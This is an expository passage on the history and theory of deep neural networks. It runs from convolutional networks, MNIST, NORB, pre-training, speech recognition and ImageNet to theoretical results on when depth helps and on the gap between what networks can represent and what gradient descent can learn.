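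The network learned without labels. After each picture, the program found the S-cells with the strongest responses, strengthened the connections that had produced them, and copied the change to every other cell in the same plane. Fukushima showed a simulated network the digits 0 to 4 in random positions, 20 times each. By the end, each digit activated its own cell in the last layer, wherever it appeared. The network could learn all ten digits only with careful tuning of its settings and of the way the digits were presented. Fukushima suspected that it had too few planes, but the computer did not have enough memory to test this.

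In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs kept the overall arrangement but trained every layer on labelled examples. They used back-propagation, a method that works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. The group's networks became known as LeNet, and the general design as the convolutional network. It works like this:

1. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5. At each position in the picture, the network multiplies the 25 pixels under the grid by the 25 weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a non-linear function.
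2. The outputs for all positions form a feature map, which is a new picture showing where the filter's pattern occurs. Each layer has several filters and so produces several maps.
3. A pooling layer shrinks each map by replacing every small block of numbers, say 2 by 2, with its average or its maximum.
4. The next layer applies new filters to the shrunken maps, and so on. Ordinary layers at the end turn the last maps into an answer.

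If the picture shifts by one pixel, the feature map shifts by one pixel and otherwise stays the same. Pooling then removes small shifts but preserves larger ones. For example, if one row of a map is 0 0 3 0 0 0 and pooling keeps the maximum of each pair, the result is 0 3 0. After a shift of one pixel, the row is 0 0 0 3 0 0, and pooling still gives 0 3 0. After a shift of two pixels, pooling gives 0 0 3.

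Stacking the layers lets small filters cover a large area. LeNet-5, the 1998 version, takes a picture of 32 by 32 pixels:

| Layer | Number of maps | Size of each map | Area of the picture behind each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filters | 6 | 28 × 28 | 5 × 5 |
| First pooling | 6 | 14 × 14 | 6 × 6 |
| Second filters | 16 | 10 × 10 | 14 × 14 |
| Second pooling | 16 | 5 × 5 | 16 × 16 |
| Third filters | 120 | 1 × 1 | 32 × 32 |

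Applying the same filter at every position in an image greatly reduces the number of weights. LeNet-5's first layer has six filters, each with 25 weights and one constant, for a total of 6 × 26 = 156 parameters. It outputs 6 × 28 × 28 = 4,704 values. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every pixel, would need 4,704 × 1,025 = 4,821,600 parameters for the same number of outputs. If each output depended only on a 5 by 5 patch but had separate weights, the layer would need 4,704 × 26 = 122,304. Small filters therefore cut the count by a factor of about 39, and sharing them cuts it by a further factor of 784. The layer would still need only 156 parameters for an image of a million pixels.

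Weight sharing also lets the network apply what it learns from an edge in one corner of a training picture to edges everywhere else, because it uses the same weights at every position. A nearest-neighbour program or a Gaussian kernel machine, by contrast, needs a stored example of a letter near every position where the letter might appear.

Bengio and LeCun call this a broad prior, because a short piece of code can specify it and it contains nothing about digits. It assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting in others. These assumptions also hold for faces and road signs, and in the late 1980s speech researchers applied the same idea along the time axis of a recording. The prior can also be wrong. On a form where a tick in the left box means "yes" and one in the right box means "no", the answer depends entirely on the tick's position,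 which a network that pooled over the entire form would lose. LeNet-5 keeps a coarse record of position up to its final layers, so it could still learn such a task. The design does not handle changes in rotation, size or lighting, so the network has to learn about those from its examples.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST, the standard test for these networks, has 60,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures of digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Its makers scaled every digit to the same size and centred it, which makes the test easy for template matching. In Bengio and LeCun's 2007 comparison, a Gaussian kernel machine still got 1.40 per cent of the test digits wrong, compared with 0.80 per cent for LeNet-5.

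Part of this gap comes from whether each method uses the arrangement of the pixels. The kernel machine doesn't. If someone rearranged the pixels of every picture in the same random order, no person could read the digits, but the distances between pictures would stay the same, and the kernel machine would still make 1.40 per cent errors. A deep network without shared filters doesn't use the arrangement either, but the best one in the comparison, a deep belief net, made 0.95 per cent errors. So depth helped even without this information, and convolution helped further.

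Another way to supply such knowledge is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples with their labels unchanged. For digits, the most useful alteration was an elastic distortion, which moves every pixel by a small random amount but makes neighbouring pixels move together, as if the digit were drawn on rubber and stretched.

| Test errors on MNIST | Original digits only | With elastic copies |
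|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.60% | 0.70% |
| Gaussian kernel machine | 1.40% | 0.67% |
| LeNet-6 (LeNet-5 with more maps) | 0.70% | 0.49% |
| LeNet-6, first layer pre-trained without labels | 0.60% | 0.39% |

The distorted copies cut the simplest network's errors by more than half, so extra examples could provide much of what the convolutional design did. The convolutional networks also improved and stayed ahead, but by then only by a few dozen digits out of 10,000, and some of the digits still misclassified were hard for people to read.

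### Toys on plain and cluttered backgrounds

In *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) introduced NORB, a data set much less suited to template matching. They photographed 50 toys in five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. They painted every toy the same green and used grey-scale pictures, so that only shape could identify it. Two cameras, about as far apart as a person's eyes, took each view from many angles and in six kinds of lighting. Half of the toys were for training and half for testing, so a learner had to recognise trucks it had never seen.

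In the easier version, each toy sits in the centre of a plain background. In the harder version, the toy can shift by up to three pixels in each direction and vary in size, tilt and brightness. It stands in front of a cluttered scene with another toy near the edge of the frame, and a sixth category contains only background. This version has 291,600 pairs of pictures for training and 58,320 for testing.

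The 2004 study trained a kernel machine on centred toys, because the machine could not handle the larger training sets in a reasonable time, and tested it on shifted toys with plain backgrounds. Its error rate was between 34 and 48 per cent, depending on how the pictures had been reduced. A convolutional network had an error rate of 7.1 per cent, but it had the advantage of being trained on shifted toys.

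By 2007, researchers had managed to train kernel machines on the full sets, and Bengio and LeCun reported these errors:

| Test errors on NORB | Gaussian kernel machine on pixels | Convolutional network | Kernel machine on the network's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred toys, plain background | 11.6% | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Shifted toys, cluttered background | 43.3% | 7.2% | 5.9% |

Random guessing among six categories would be wrong about 83 per cent of the time, so the kernel machine had learned something from the cluttered pictures. But clutter and shifts nearly quadrupled its error rate, while barely changing the network's.

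As with the small motif on a background of random dots, most of the distance between two of these pictures comes from the background. Suppose a toy covers a quarter of the picture. Two trucks seen from the same angle typically differ by 20 grey levels at each of the toy's pixels, while a truck and a car differ by 40. On a plain background, the average squared difference per pixel is 0.25 × 20² = 100 between the trucks and 0.25 × 40² = 400 between the truck and the car, so the other truck is closer. If each toy has its own scene behind it, and the backgrounds typically differ by 60 grey levels, both averages rise by 0.75 × 60² = 2,700, to 2,800 and 3,100. If the other truck's background happens to differ by 64 levels instead of 60, its average rises to 3,172, and the car is now closer.

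Each small filter responds to part of the scene instead of summing over all of it. Background edges also activate some of the early filters, but they seldom form the combinations that later layers respond to, and training reduces the weights on patterns that do not help the network classify the image. The remaining errors were mostly understandable. In the 2004 study, for example, the network classified 20 per cent of the cars as trucks.

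The last column of the table uses the same kind of Gaussian kernel machine as the first, but its input is the 80 or 100 numbers from the network's next-to-last layer instead of pixels. This cut its error rate on the cluttered pictures from 43.3 to 5.9 per cent, which was also lower than that of the network's own final layer. The kernel machine had done badly on pixels because it measured distance between raw pixel values.

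Bengio and LeCun had reason to favor these networks, since LeCun had developed them and the two wrote the chapter to argue for deep learning. They gave the kernel machine raw pixels and tuned only the kernel's width and one other setting, whereas most people using kernel machines for vision at the time first computed hand-designed features such as counts of edge directions. Raw pixels suited a test of what a machine can learn with little human help, but the comparison did not show whether a network would beat a kernel machine that had good features.

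In the 2004 study, the network's error on the cluttered set was also much lower with two camera views (16.7 per cent) than with one (39.9 per cent). The two views differ more for near objects than for far ones, which helps to separate a toy from the scene behind it. Most of the later improvement from 16.7 to 7.2 per cent probably came from longer training. The 2004 network had processed each training pair less than once on average, and the 2007 network had a similar error, 16.4 per cent, after a single pass.

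### Pre-training one layer at a time

Convolutional networks with five to seven layers trained well, but fully connected networks of that depth usually did no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often did worse. The common explanation was that training from random weights got stuck in a poor solution. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh proposed a way around this. The procedure, later known as layer-wise pre-training, is simplest to describe with auto-encoders:

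1. Train the first layer without labels. The layer turns the input x into a representation f(x), and a temporary second layer g tries to rebuild the input from it. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − g(f(x))‖².
2. Discard g, keep f, and run all the examples through it.
3. Train the next layer in the same way, using the outputs of the layer below as its input, and repeat for as many layers as needed.
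4. Add an output layer and train the whole network on labelled examples, starting from these weights.

Hinton's group trained each layer as a restricted Boltzmann machine, but auto-encoders gave similar results. A later method randomly erased between a fifth and a half of the numbers in each input and trained the auto-encoder to rebuild the complete input, so it had to learn how the parts of an input relate.

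Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues concluded in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that pre-training helped mainly by starting the labelled training near a good solution. They also tried training each layer separately with labels, which worked less well. A layer trained this way keeps only what it needs to predict the label by itself, so it can discard information that later layers would have used.

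Pre-training could also use unlabelled examples. Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, explains why this might work. If each category occupies its own manifold, with few examples in the gaps between, then learning where the examples lie already gives much of the information needed to tell the categories apart. In the guide, revised in September 2012, Bengio also says that pre-training followed by training on labelled examples usually generalises better than starting from random weights.

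In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers and 12 million weights on distorted MNIST digits, without pre-training or convolution, and got an error rate of 0.35 per cent. Researchers had also found better ways to choose the size of the random starting weights, and were replacing S-shaped non-linear functions with the rectifier, which turns negative numbers into zero. Both changes made it easier to train deep networks from a random start.

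With enough labelled data, the benefit of pre-training mostly disappeared. Frank Seide's group at Microsoft compared networks with and without pre-training on 300 hours of telephone speech. With three hidden layers, pre-training cut the word error rate from 20.0 to 18.4 per cent, but with seven it changed it by only 0.3 points. Most researchers soon stopped pre-training layer by layer for tasks with many labels, though it remained useful for a while where labels were scarce. Training on unlabelled data later returned on a far larger scale, with all the layers trained together.

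### Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

Most speech recognisers in 2009 still used hidden Markov models. To calculate the probability that a state produces a given slice of sound, they used a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions over the space of sound measurements. A mixture is local in the same way as a Gaussian kernel machine.

The new systems kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the mixtures with a deep network. The network takes a window of about 11 slices, roughly a tenth of a second, and outputs the probability of each state given the sound. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, so the system divides the network's output by how common the state is:

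P(sound | state) is proportional to P(state | sound) / P(state).

If a state accounts for 0.1 per cent of all slices and the network gives it a probability of 10 per cent, its score is 100.

The earliest success was on TIMIT, a collection of sentences read aloud by Americans, with about three hours of speech for training. The task is to identify phonemes. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton reported an error rate of 23.0 per cent, compared with 24.4 for the best earlier system. Deep networks later reached 20.7 per cent, but a well-tuned Gaussian system reached 21.7. A one-point lead on a small set of carefully read sentences did not persuade most speech researchers to change their methods.

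Switchboard was much harder, because it consists of telephone conversations between strangers. In 2011 Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu trained a network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each on 309 hours of these calls. The network gave probabilities for more than 9,000 states. On one standard set of test calls, the word error rate fell from 27.4 per cent with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5 per cent. This was a third fewer errors, while improvements in speech recognition usually came a few per cent at a time.

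In 2012, groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published their results together in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. They were competitors with different recordings and different software, so a mistake or a lucky choice by one group could not explain the pattern:

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
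| Switchboard, Fisher test calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Switchboard, Hub5'00 test calls | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The gains varied a good deal. Broadcast news, where trained speakers talk into good microphones, improved by little more than one point. The competing Gaussian systems were also mature after decades of refinement.

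### ImageNet, 2012

The objection to the NORB comparison was that the kernel machine had only raw pixels. In the yearly ImageNet contest, rivals to learned layers could use any features they liked. The contest was based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled internet photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began publishing in 2009. It used 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, including more than 100 breeds of dog. Because a photograph often shows more than one thing, each system made five guesses per photograph and was marked correct if any of them matched the label. The organisers kept the test labels secret.

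The runner-up in 2012, a team from the University of Tokyo, used the best hand-designed approach of the time. Their system described small patches of each photograph by their edge directions, produced one long list of numbers summarising how the patches differed from typical ones, and gave the list to a linear classifier. The system's error rate was 26.2 per cent.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winner, a convolutional network with five layers of filters followed by three fully connected layers. It had 60 million weights, about 1,000 times as many as LeNet-5. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had also trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million photographs, and had an error rate of 15.3 per cent. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's photographs gave an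 error rate of 16.4 per cent. A single one had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, still eight points better than the runner-up.

Many vision researchers had doubted that networks could handle ordinary photographs, but this result quickly changed their minds. By 2014, nearly all the leading entries in the contest were convolutional networks.

### Data, graphics processors and depth

The winning network of 2012 was very similar in outline to LeNet-5, which was 14 years older. The delay was partly because such a large network needed a lot of data to avoid overfitting. Its 60 million weights could memorise far more than 1.2 million labels. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on random 224 by 224 cut-outs from pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, together with their mirror images, which gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 overlapping versions of each photograph. They reported that without these the network overfitted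 so badly that they would have had to use a much smaller one. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend too heavily on particular others.

Data alone would not have been enough, because the older methods gained less from it. On the Fisher test calls, a Gaussian system trained on about 2,000 hours of speech had an error rate of 18.6 per cent after processing each recording several times. The deep network reached 18.5 per cent with 309 hours of training speech and a single pass.

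Graphics processors, chips designed for video games that perform many simple calculations at the same time, made training on this much data practical. The 2012 network needs about 0.7 billion multiplications to process one picture, and training takes about three times as many. Ninety passes through 1.2 million pictures therefore come to

0.7 billion × 3 × 90 × 1.2 million ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷ multiplications.

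At one multiplication per clock tick, the 200-megahertz processor that trained LeNet-5 in two or three days would have taken about 36 years to train AlexNet. Two gaming graphics cards did it in five to six days. The faster hardware allowed researchers to train a large network many times and learn from the failures, though it did not change what the network could represent.

Depth is the easiest of the three to isolate, because an experimenter can change it while keeping the data and the computer the same. Seide's group did this on the Hub5'00 calls with an early version of their system:

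| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 24.2% |
| 3 | 2,048 | 18.4% |
| 5 | 2,048 | 17.2% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 17.1% |
| 1 | 4,634 | 22.6% |
| 1 | 16,384 | 22.1% |

The single-layer network of 4,634 units had about as many weights as the seven-layer network, but its error rate was 5.5 points higher, and widening it to more than 16,000 units hardly helped. On ImageNet, removing any one of the middle layers raised first-guess error by about two points, although each of those layers held only about 1 per cent of the weights. These experiments compare networks trained with practical methods, so they do not prove that a wide single layer could never do as well.

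### The same tests now

All of these scores are history. Later systems have gone far beyond them on the same tests:

| Test | Network of this period | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.39% (2006) | 0.09% (2020) |
| TIMIT phonemes | 20.7% (2012) | 8.3% (2020) |
| Switchboard, Hub5'00 calls | 16.1% (2011) | 4.3% (2021) |
| ImageNet, first guess only | 36.7% (2012) | 9.0% (2022) |

Professional transcribers have an error rate of 5 to 6 per cent on the Switchboard calls. The ImageNet contest ended in 2017, when the winning system had an error rate of 2.25 per cent with five guesses per image. Several of the later systems learned from far more data than the original training sets contain. The top systems in the speech and ImageNet rows use transformers, a design with less built-in knowledge of pictures and sound.

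Harrington and colleagues put the word error rate of the best speech recognisers at 20 to 30 per cent in 2005 and about 4.4 per cent in 2026, averaged over a public collection of test recordings. The best system now has an error rate of about 2 per cent on speech read aloud and 5 to 12 per cent on spontaneous speech.

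## What depth can represent and what training can find, 1986 to 2026

On telephone speech, a network with seven hidden layers made far fewer errors than a network with one, even when the single layer had as many weights. Either no single-layer network of that size can do as well, or one exists and training doesn't find it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. The mathematics of what a small network can compute is older than deep learning, because chip designers face the same choice between deep and shallow arrangements of logic gates.

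### Parity in logic circuits

Bengio and LeCun compare circuits for parity, here the test of whether a list of N bits contains an odd number of 1s. An exclusive-or gate computes it for two bits. Longer lists allow several designs:

- A chain of N − 1 gates goes through the list and combines the running result with each new bit. For 20 bits it has 19 gates in 19 layers.
- A tree combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. It also has 19 gates, but in only five layers.
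- A two-layer formula feeds a row of AND gates into one OR gate. It needs 2^(N−1) AND gates, or 524,288 for 20 bits, which is also the number of Gaussians a kernel machine needs.

Each AND gate must check every bit. If a gate ignored one, its output would stay the same when that bit flipped, but flipping any bit changes the parity, so the formula would be wrong for one of the two inputs. A gate that checks every bit responds to exactly one input. Half of the 2ᴺ inputs have an odd number of 1s, and each of them needs its own gate.

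Two more layers make the circuit far smaller. If 100 bits are split into ten groups of ten, a two-layer formula can compute the parity of each group with 512 AND gates, and another can combine the ten results with 512 more. The resulting four-layer circuit has 5,632 AND gates, compared with 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, in a two-layer formula for all 100 bits.

In 1986 the Swedish computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that a circuit computing the parity of N bits with k layers of AND and OR gates must grow exponentially with N^(1/(k−1)). Known constructions come close to this limit. He also proved that for every k, some functions have a small circuit with k + 1 layers but need an exponentially large one with k.

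Bengio and LeCun concluded that most functions with a compact deep circuit would need a very large shallow one. Håstad's theorem doesn't establish this, because it concerns particular functions. They also pointed out that only a tiny fraction of all functions have a short two-layer formula, but the same is true at any depth. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that there are far more functions of N bits than there are small circuits of any kind. Extra layers save gates only when the function has some regularity that a circuit can exploit by computing intermediate results.

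Whether a function needs depth also depends on the kind of gate. A unit in a neural network adds up weighted inputs, which an AND gate can't do. One hidden layer of N threshold units is enough to compute parity, with the same alternating weights of +1 and −1 that Minsky and Papert's four-pixel example needs. Parity is the standard example used to prove that logic circuits need depth, but it doesn't show that neural networks do, so theorists had to find other functions.

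### Folding a line

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, built one from a tent-shaped function of a single number between 0 and 1:

T(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½).

It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0. It takes two rectifiers, the units that turn negative numbers into zero. A deep network can apply T to its own output again and again, one layer at a time:

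| x | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Two layers | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Three layers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

T folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its full length. Any function the later layers compute on the interval therefore appears twice, the second time in mirror image, so each added layer doubles the number of teeth. Ten layers of two units each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 straight pieces.

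The output of a single hidden layer is a sum of rectifiers, and its slope changes only where one of them switches on or off. With m units there are at most m such points, so the output has at most m + 1 linear pieces. A single layer therefore needs 1,023 units to produce the 1,024 pieces that the deep network produces with 20.

The same counting works for any number of layers. Adding a function with a pieces to one with b pieces gives at most a + b pieces, while feeding one into the other can give a × b. A network with l layers of m rectifiers therefore has at most (2m)ˡ pieces. The number of layers is in the exponent and the number of units only in the base. Telgarsky placed n = 2ᵏ points evenly along the line, gave them alternating labels, and proved that such a network gets at least a fraction

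(n − 4(2m)ˡ) / 3n

of them wrong. For k = 20, which means about a million points, two layers of 100 units get at least 28 per cent wrong. The sawtooth gets them all right.

This also shows how few units a deep network needs to represent the function that flips with the sign of sin(x). That function changes sign 95 times between 0 and 300, and a kernel machine needs at least 48 Gaussians to represent it. A seven-layer network with 14 units can compute a sawtooth that crosses its halfway level 128 times.

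Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the argument to convolutional networks and to any number of inputs. For every k, there is a function that a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, but that no network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. At k = 10, the deep network has 2,008 layers and about three times as many units as the shallow networks the theorem rules out, so depth does not yet save units. At k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, while the theorem rules out networks with up to 20 layers and about a million units.

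Telgarsky also proved that functions like this are rare. To fit random labels, even a deep network needs roughly as many weights as there are data points, up to factors that depend on depth.

### More than one input

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues had already described layers as folds in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). Taking the absolute value of both coordinates folds a sheet of paper twice, so that all four quadrants lie on top of one another. Anything a later layer computes on the folded sheet then applies to all four quadrants. A network of rectifiers divides its input space into regions and computes a single weighted sum within each, and every fold multiplies the number of regions.

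In a network with two inputs, each unit in a single layer draws one line across the plane, so 20 units divide it into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions. The same 20 units arranged in five layers of four can produce 4⁴ × 11 = 2,816 regions, because each of the first four layers can fold the plane into quarters and the four lines in the last layer can make 11 regions.

That is the most a network can achieve when someone chooses the weights for the purpose. Montúfar and colleagues point out that slightly different weights would give at least as many regions, so the construction doesn't depend on exact values, although such weights may still be very rare. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites work by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick on the average number of regions instead of the maximum. They found that along a line through the input space, a network with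 random weights has a number of pieces roughly proportional to its total number of units, however those units are arranged in layers. Training did not change this much, so ordinary deep networks don't seem to do the extreme folding they are capable of.

The sawtooth compares very deep networks with shallower ones, whereas *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) compares networks with two hidden layers and one. It uses a function that depends, roughly speaking, only on the input's distance from the centre of the space. A network with two hidden layers can easily compute this function. The first layer approximates the square of each coordinate, the squares add up to the squared distance, and the second layer applies the right function to that sum. A network with one hidden layer can't get below a certain fixed error unless its width grows exponentially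 with the number of inputs d. Each hidden unit's output varies in only one direction, but the target varies in every direction alike, and a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are far apart.

Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, found the same kind of gap for a more ordinary task, deciding whether a point is inside a ball. But Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019) found a limit to these results. Their hard functions of distance oscillate faster as inputs are added. If the slope of such a function has to stay below a fixed value, one hidden layer of moderate size can approximate it to any fixed accuracy. Bresler and Nagaraj (2020), in *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth*, also found that extra layers help most with less smooth functions. In these theorems,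 at least, a large benefit from depth requires a highly varying function.

### Counting weights by size

All of these comparisons count units. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, instead limit the size of the weights and allow any number of units. By that measure, a deep network has no advantage over a shallow one in representing the sawtooth.

The trick depends on stretching. If the tent reaches a height of only ½, its output stays on the rising half of the next tent, and there is no second fold. Each layer has to stretch its input back to full length, so after ten layers the slope is 2¹⁰. Nakhleh and Nowak's measure increases with this stretching, and for a sawtooth with ten folds it is at least a million at any depth. For functions of one number, they prove that a network with one hidden layer can compute anything a deep rectifier network can, with at most twice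 the measure.

With two or more inputs, a second hidden layer does help, because some pyramid-shaped functions can be represented with a finite weight norm using two hidden layers but not with one. Nobody knows whether a third hidden layer helps further.

Their measure may not be the right one. Weights of 2 and 4 are ordinary, and standard training doesn't limit how much the layers together stretch their input. Nakhleh and Nowak cite 2024 work in which three layers keep their advantage over two when networks are measured by the sum of their squared weights, which is closer to what practitioners penalise. Telgarsky warned in 2015 that an analysis based on slopes could make the benefit of depth disappear. Still, a function that swings from 0 to 1 when its input changes by a thousandth is a strange model for recognising cats, and most of the advantage in the sawtooth theorems comes from functions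 like that.

### Functions built from two-input parts

In 2017 Tomaso Poggio, who had worked with Marr on stereo vision, Hrushikesh Mhaskar and colleagues proposed a different reason for depth. It doesn't need wild oscillation, only a target function that is itself built in stages. Take a function of eight inputs with the form of a binary tree:

f = h₇( h₅( h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₆( h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈) ) ).

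Each part h depends on only two numbers. If no part's output changes by more than its inputs do, a network can approximate one part to within ε by dividing a square into patches of side ε and fitting each patch. This takes about (1/ε)² patches. For ε = 0.1, that is 100 per part, or 700 for all seven. A method that doesn't use the tree has to cover an eight-dimensional cube, which takes (1/ε)⁸ = 100 million patches.

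Errors build up through the levels, so an error of ε in each part can become 3ε after three levels. Keeping the overall error to 0.1 therefore requires parts accurate to 0.033, which takes 900 patches each, or 6,300 in total. In general, the deep network needs on the order of d·ε^(−2) parameters and the shallow one on the order of ε^(−d).

The deep network's wiring has to follow the tree, or at least contain it. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), which Poggio co-wrote, applies this to convolutional networks and concludes that they escape the curse of dimensionality because each filter covers a small patch. Using the same filter everywhere is a separate way to save parameters, although in LeNet-5's first layer it reduced the parameter count by a much larger factor than the small patches did.

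The figure for shallow networks applies to the hardest smooth functions of d inputs, and some tree-shaped functions are much easier. For example, the sum x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈ is a tree of two-input additions, but a single unit can compute it.

Depth without such structure doesn't escape the curse of dimensionality either. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) proves that fully connected deep networks learn general smooth functions about as fast as Stone's 1982 limit allows. But even at that limit, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the input.

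Parameters are only part of the cost, since the network also needs examples. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, prove a guarantee for networks that have more weights than examples, as most modern ones do, provided the weights aren't too large. Here is how many times more examples it takes to cut the squared error tenfold, if each part has a limited slope:

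| What the guarantee covers | 8 inputs | 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Any function with a limited slope | 10⁵ | 10⁵¹³ |
| Binary tree, fewer weights than examples | 100 | 100 |
| Binary tree, any number of weights (Huang and colleagues) | 10²⁰ | 10⁶² |

The middle row comes from earlier results and leaves out logarithmic factors. The last row matters in theory because the number of inputs enters the exponent only through its logarithm, but the bound is useless in practice. With eight inputs, it is far worse than a bound that ignores the tree. Huang and colleagues do not know whether their bound is the best possible. All three rows describe the network that fits the examples best, which training does not necessarily find.

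### Every efficient program has this form

How many functions are built from small parts? Danhofer and colleagues call a function compositionally sparse if it combines a moderate number of parts (at most a polynomial in d), each with a small, fixed number of inputs. They prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is of this kind. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives another version of the proof:

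1. Write the inputs and outputs with a fixed number of bits.
2. Unroll the program into a circuit. One step of a simple computer changes a few symbols, depending on a few others, so gates with at most three inputs can carry it out.
3. Replace each gate with a few neural units. For example, max(0, x + y − 1) is an AND gate when x and y are 0 or 1.

A program that takes a reasonable number of steps can be written as a deep network of reasonable size. Brains recognise faces in a fraction of a second, so some efficient program can probably do it too. If so, a compact deep network for recognising faces exists.

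The theorem also covers sorting a list, working out a payroll and encrypting a message, so compositional sparsity, which all of these share, can't explain why networks learn to see. As Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1986 that if secure encryption of a standard kind is possible, some small circuits produce outputs that no efficient method can learn to predict from examples. Those circuits are compositionally sparse too, so the theorem establishes a good deal about what networks can represent but almost nothing about what they can learn.

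Danhofer and colleagues reply that learning becomes feasible when the examples include intermediate results. Parity is easy to learn if each training example shows the running parity after every bit, because the learner then only has to discover exclusive-or. But a photograph labelled "cat" doesn't include any intermediate results.

### Copying deep networks into shallow ones

Researchers could also test the need for depth directly, by trying to train shallow networks better. In 2014 Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana trained networks with one hidden layer to copy a deep network's outputs. For each slice of speech, the shallow network had to reproduce the scores the deep one gave to every possible sound, and not just the correct label. On the TIMIT phoneme test they got these results:

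| Network | Trained on | Phoneme errors |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Labels | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers, about as many weights | Labels | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | Deep networks' scores | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | Deep networks' scores | 20.0% |

The shallow networks trained on labels and on scores were the same size, so a shallow network that matched the deep one existed, but ordinary training on the labels had not found it. The scores help because they carry more information than a label. For instance, they show that a sound labeled "p" was nearly a "b".

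The shallow students did not fully match the networks they copied. Those networks were convolutional, and their averaged output had an error rate of 18.5 per cent. Even a student with 400,000 units made more errors. In 2017 Gregor Urban, Caruana and others repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and searched much harder for good training settings. The networks being copied got about 94 per cent right. Students without convolution never passed 75 per cent, those with one convolutional layer stayed below 90, and only those with several came close to the networks they copied.

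Depth therefore seems to matter more for photographs than for TIMIT's short slices of carefully read speech. Neither experiment rules out a good shallow network for photographs, since training a network to copy a teacher may also fail to find one. But such a network is of little practical use if training can't find it even with the best available teacher.

### Parity again, with gradient descent

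The difference between what a network can represent and what training can find is clearest for parity. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah picked a secret subset of d bits and labelled random inputs by the parity of the bits in that subset. They then used gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, to train networks large enough to represent the parity of any subset. Training took longer as d grew, and at d = 30 the networks never did better than guessing.

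Each training step depends on the correlation between the labels and some quantity the network computes from the inputs. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of one fixed quantity with all 2³⁰ parities add up to a constant, so each parity accounts for about a billionth of the total on average. The step is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct. Detecting the difference above the random variation between examples would take about a billion examples per step.

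Each example is an equation in 30 unknown bits, so Gaussian elimination can find the subset from about 40 examples in a few thousand operations. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a learner choosing among short programs needs few examples for parity. A small network can represent the answer, but gradient descent doesn't find it.

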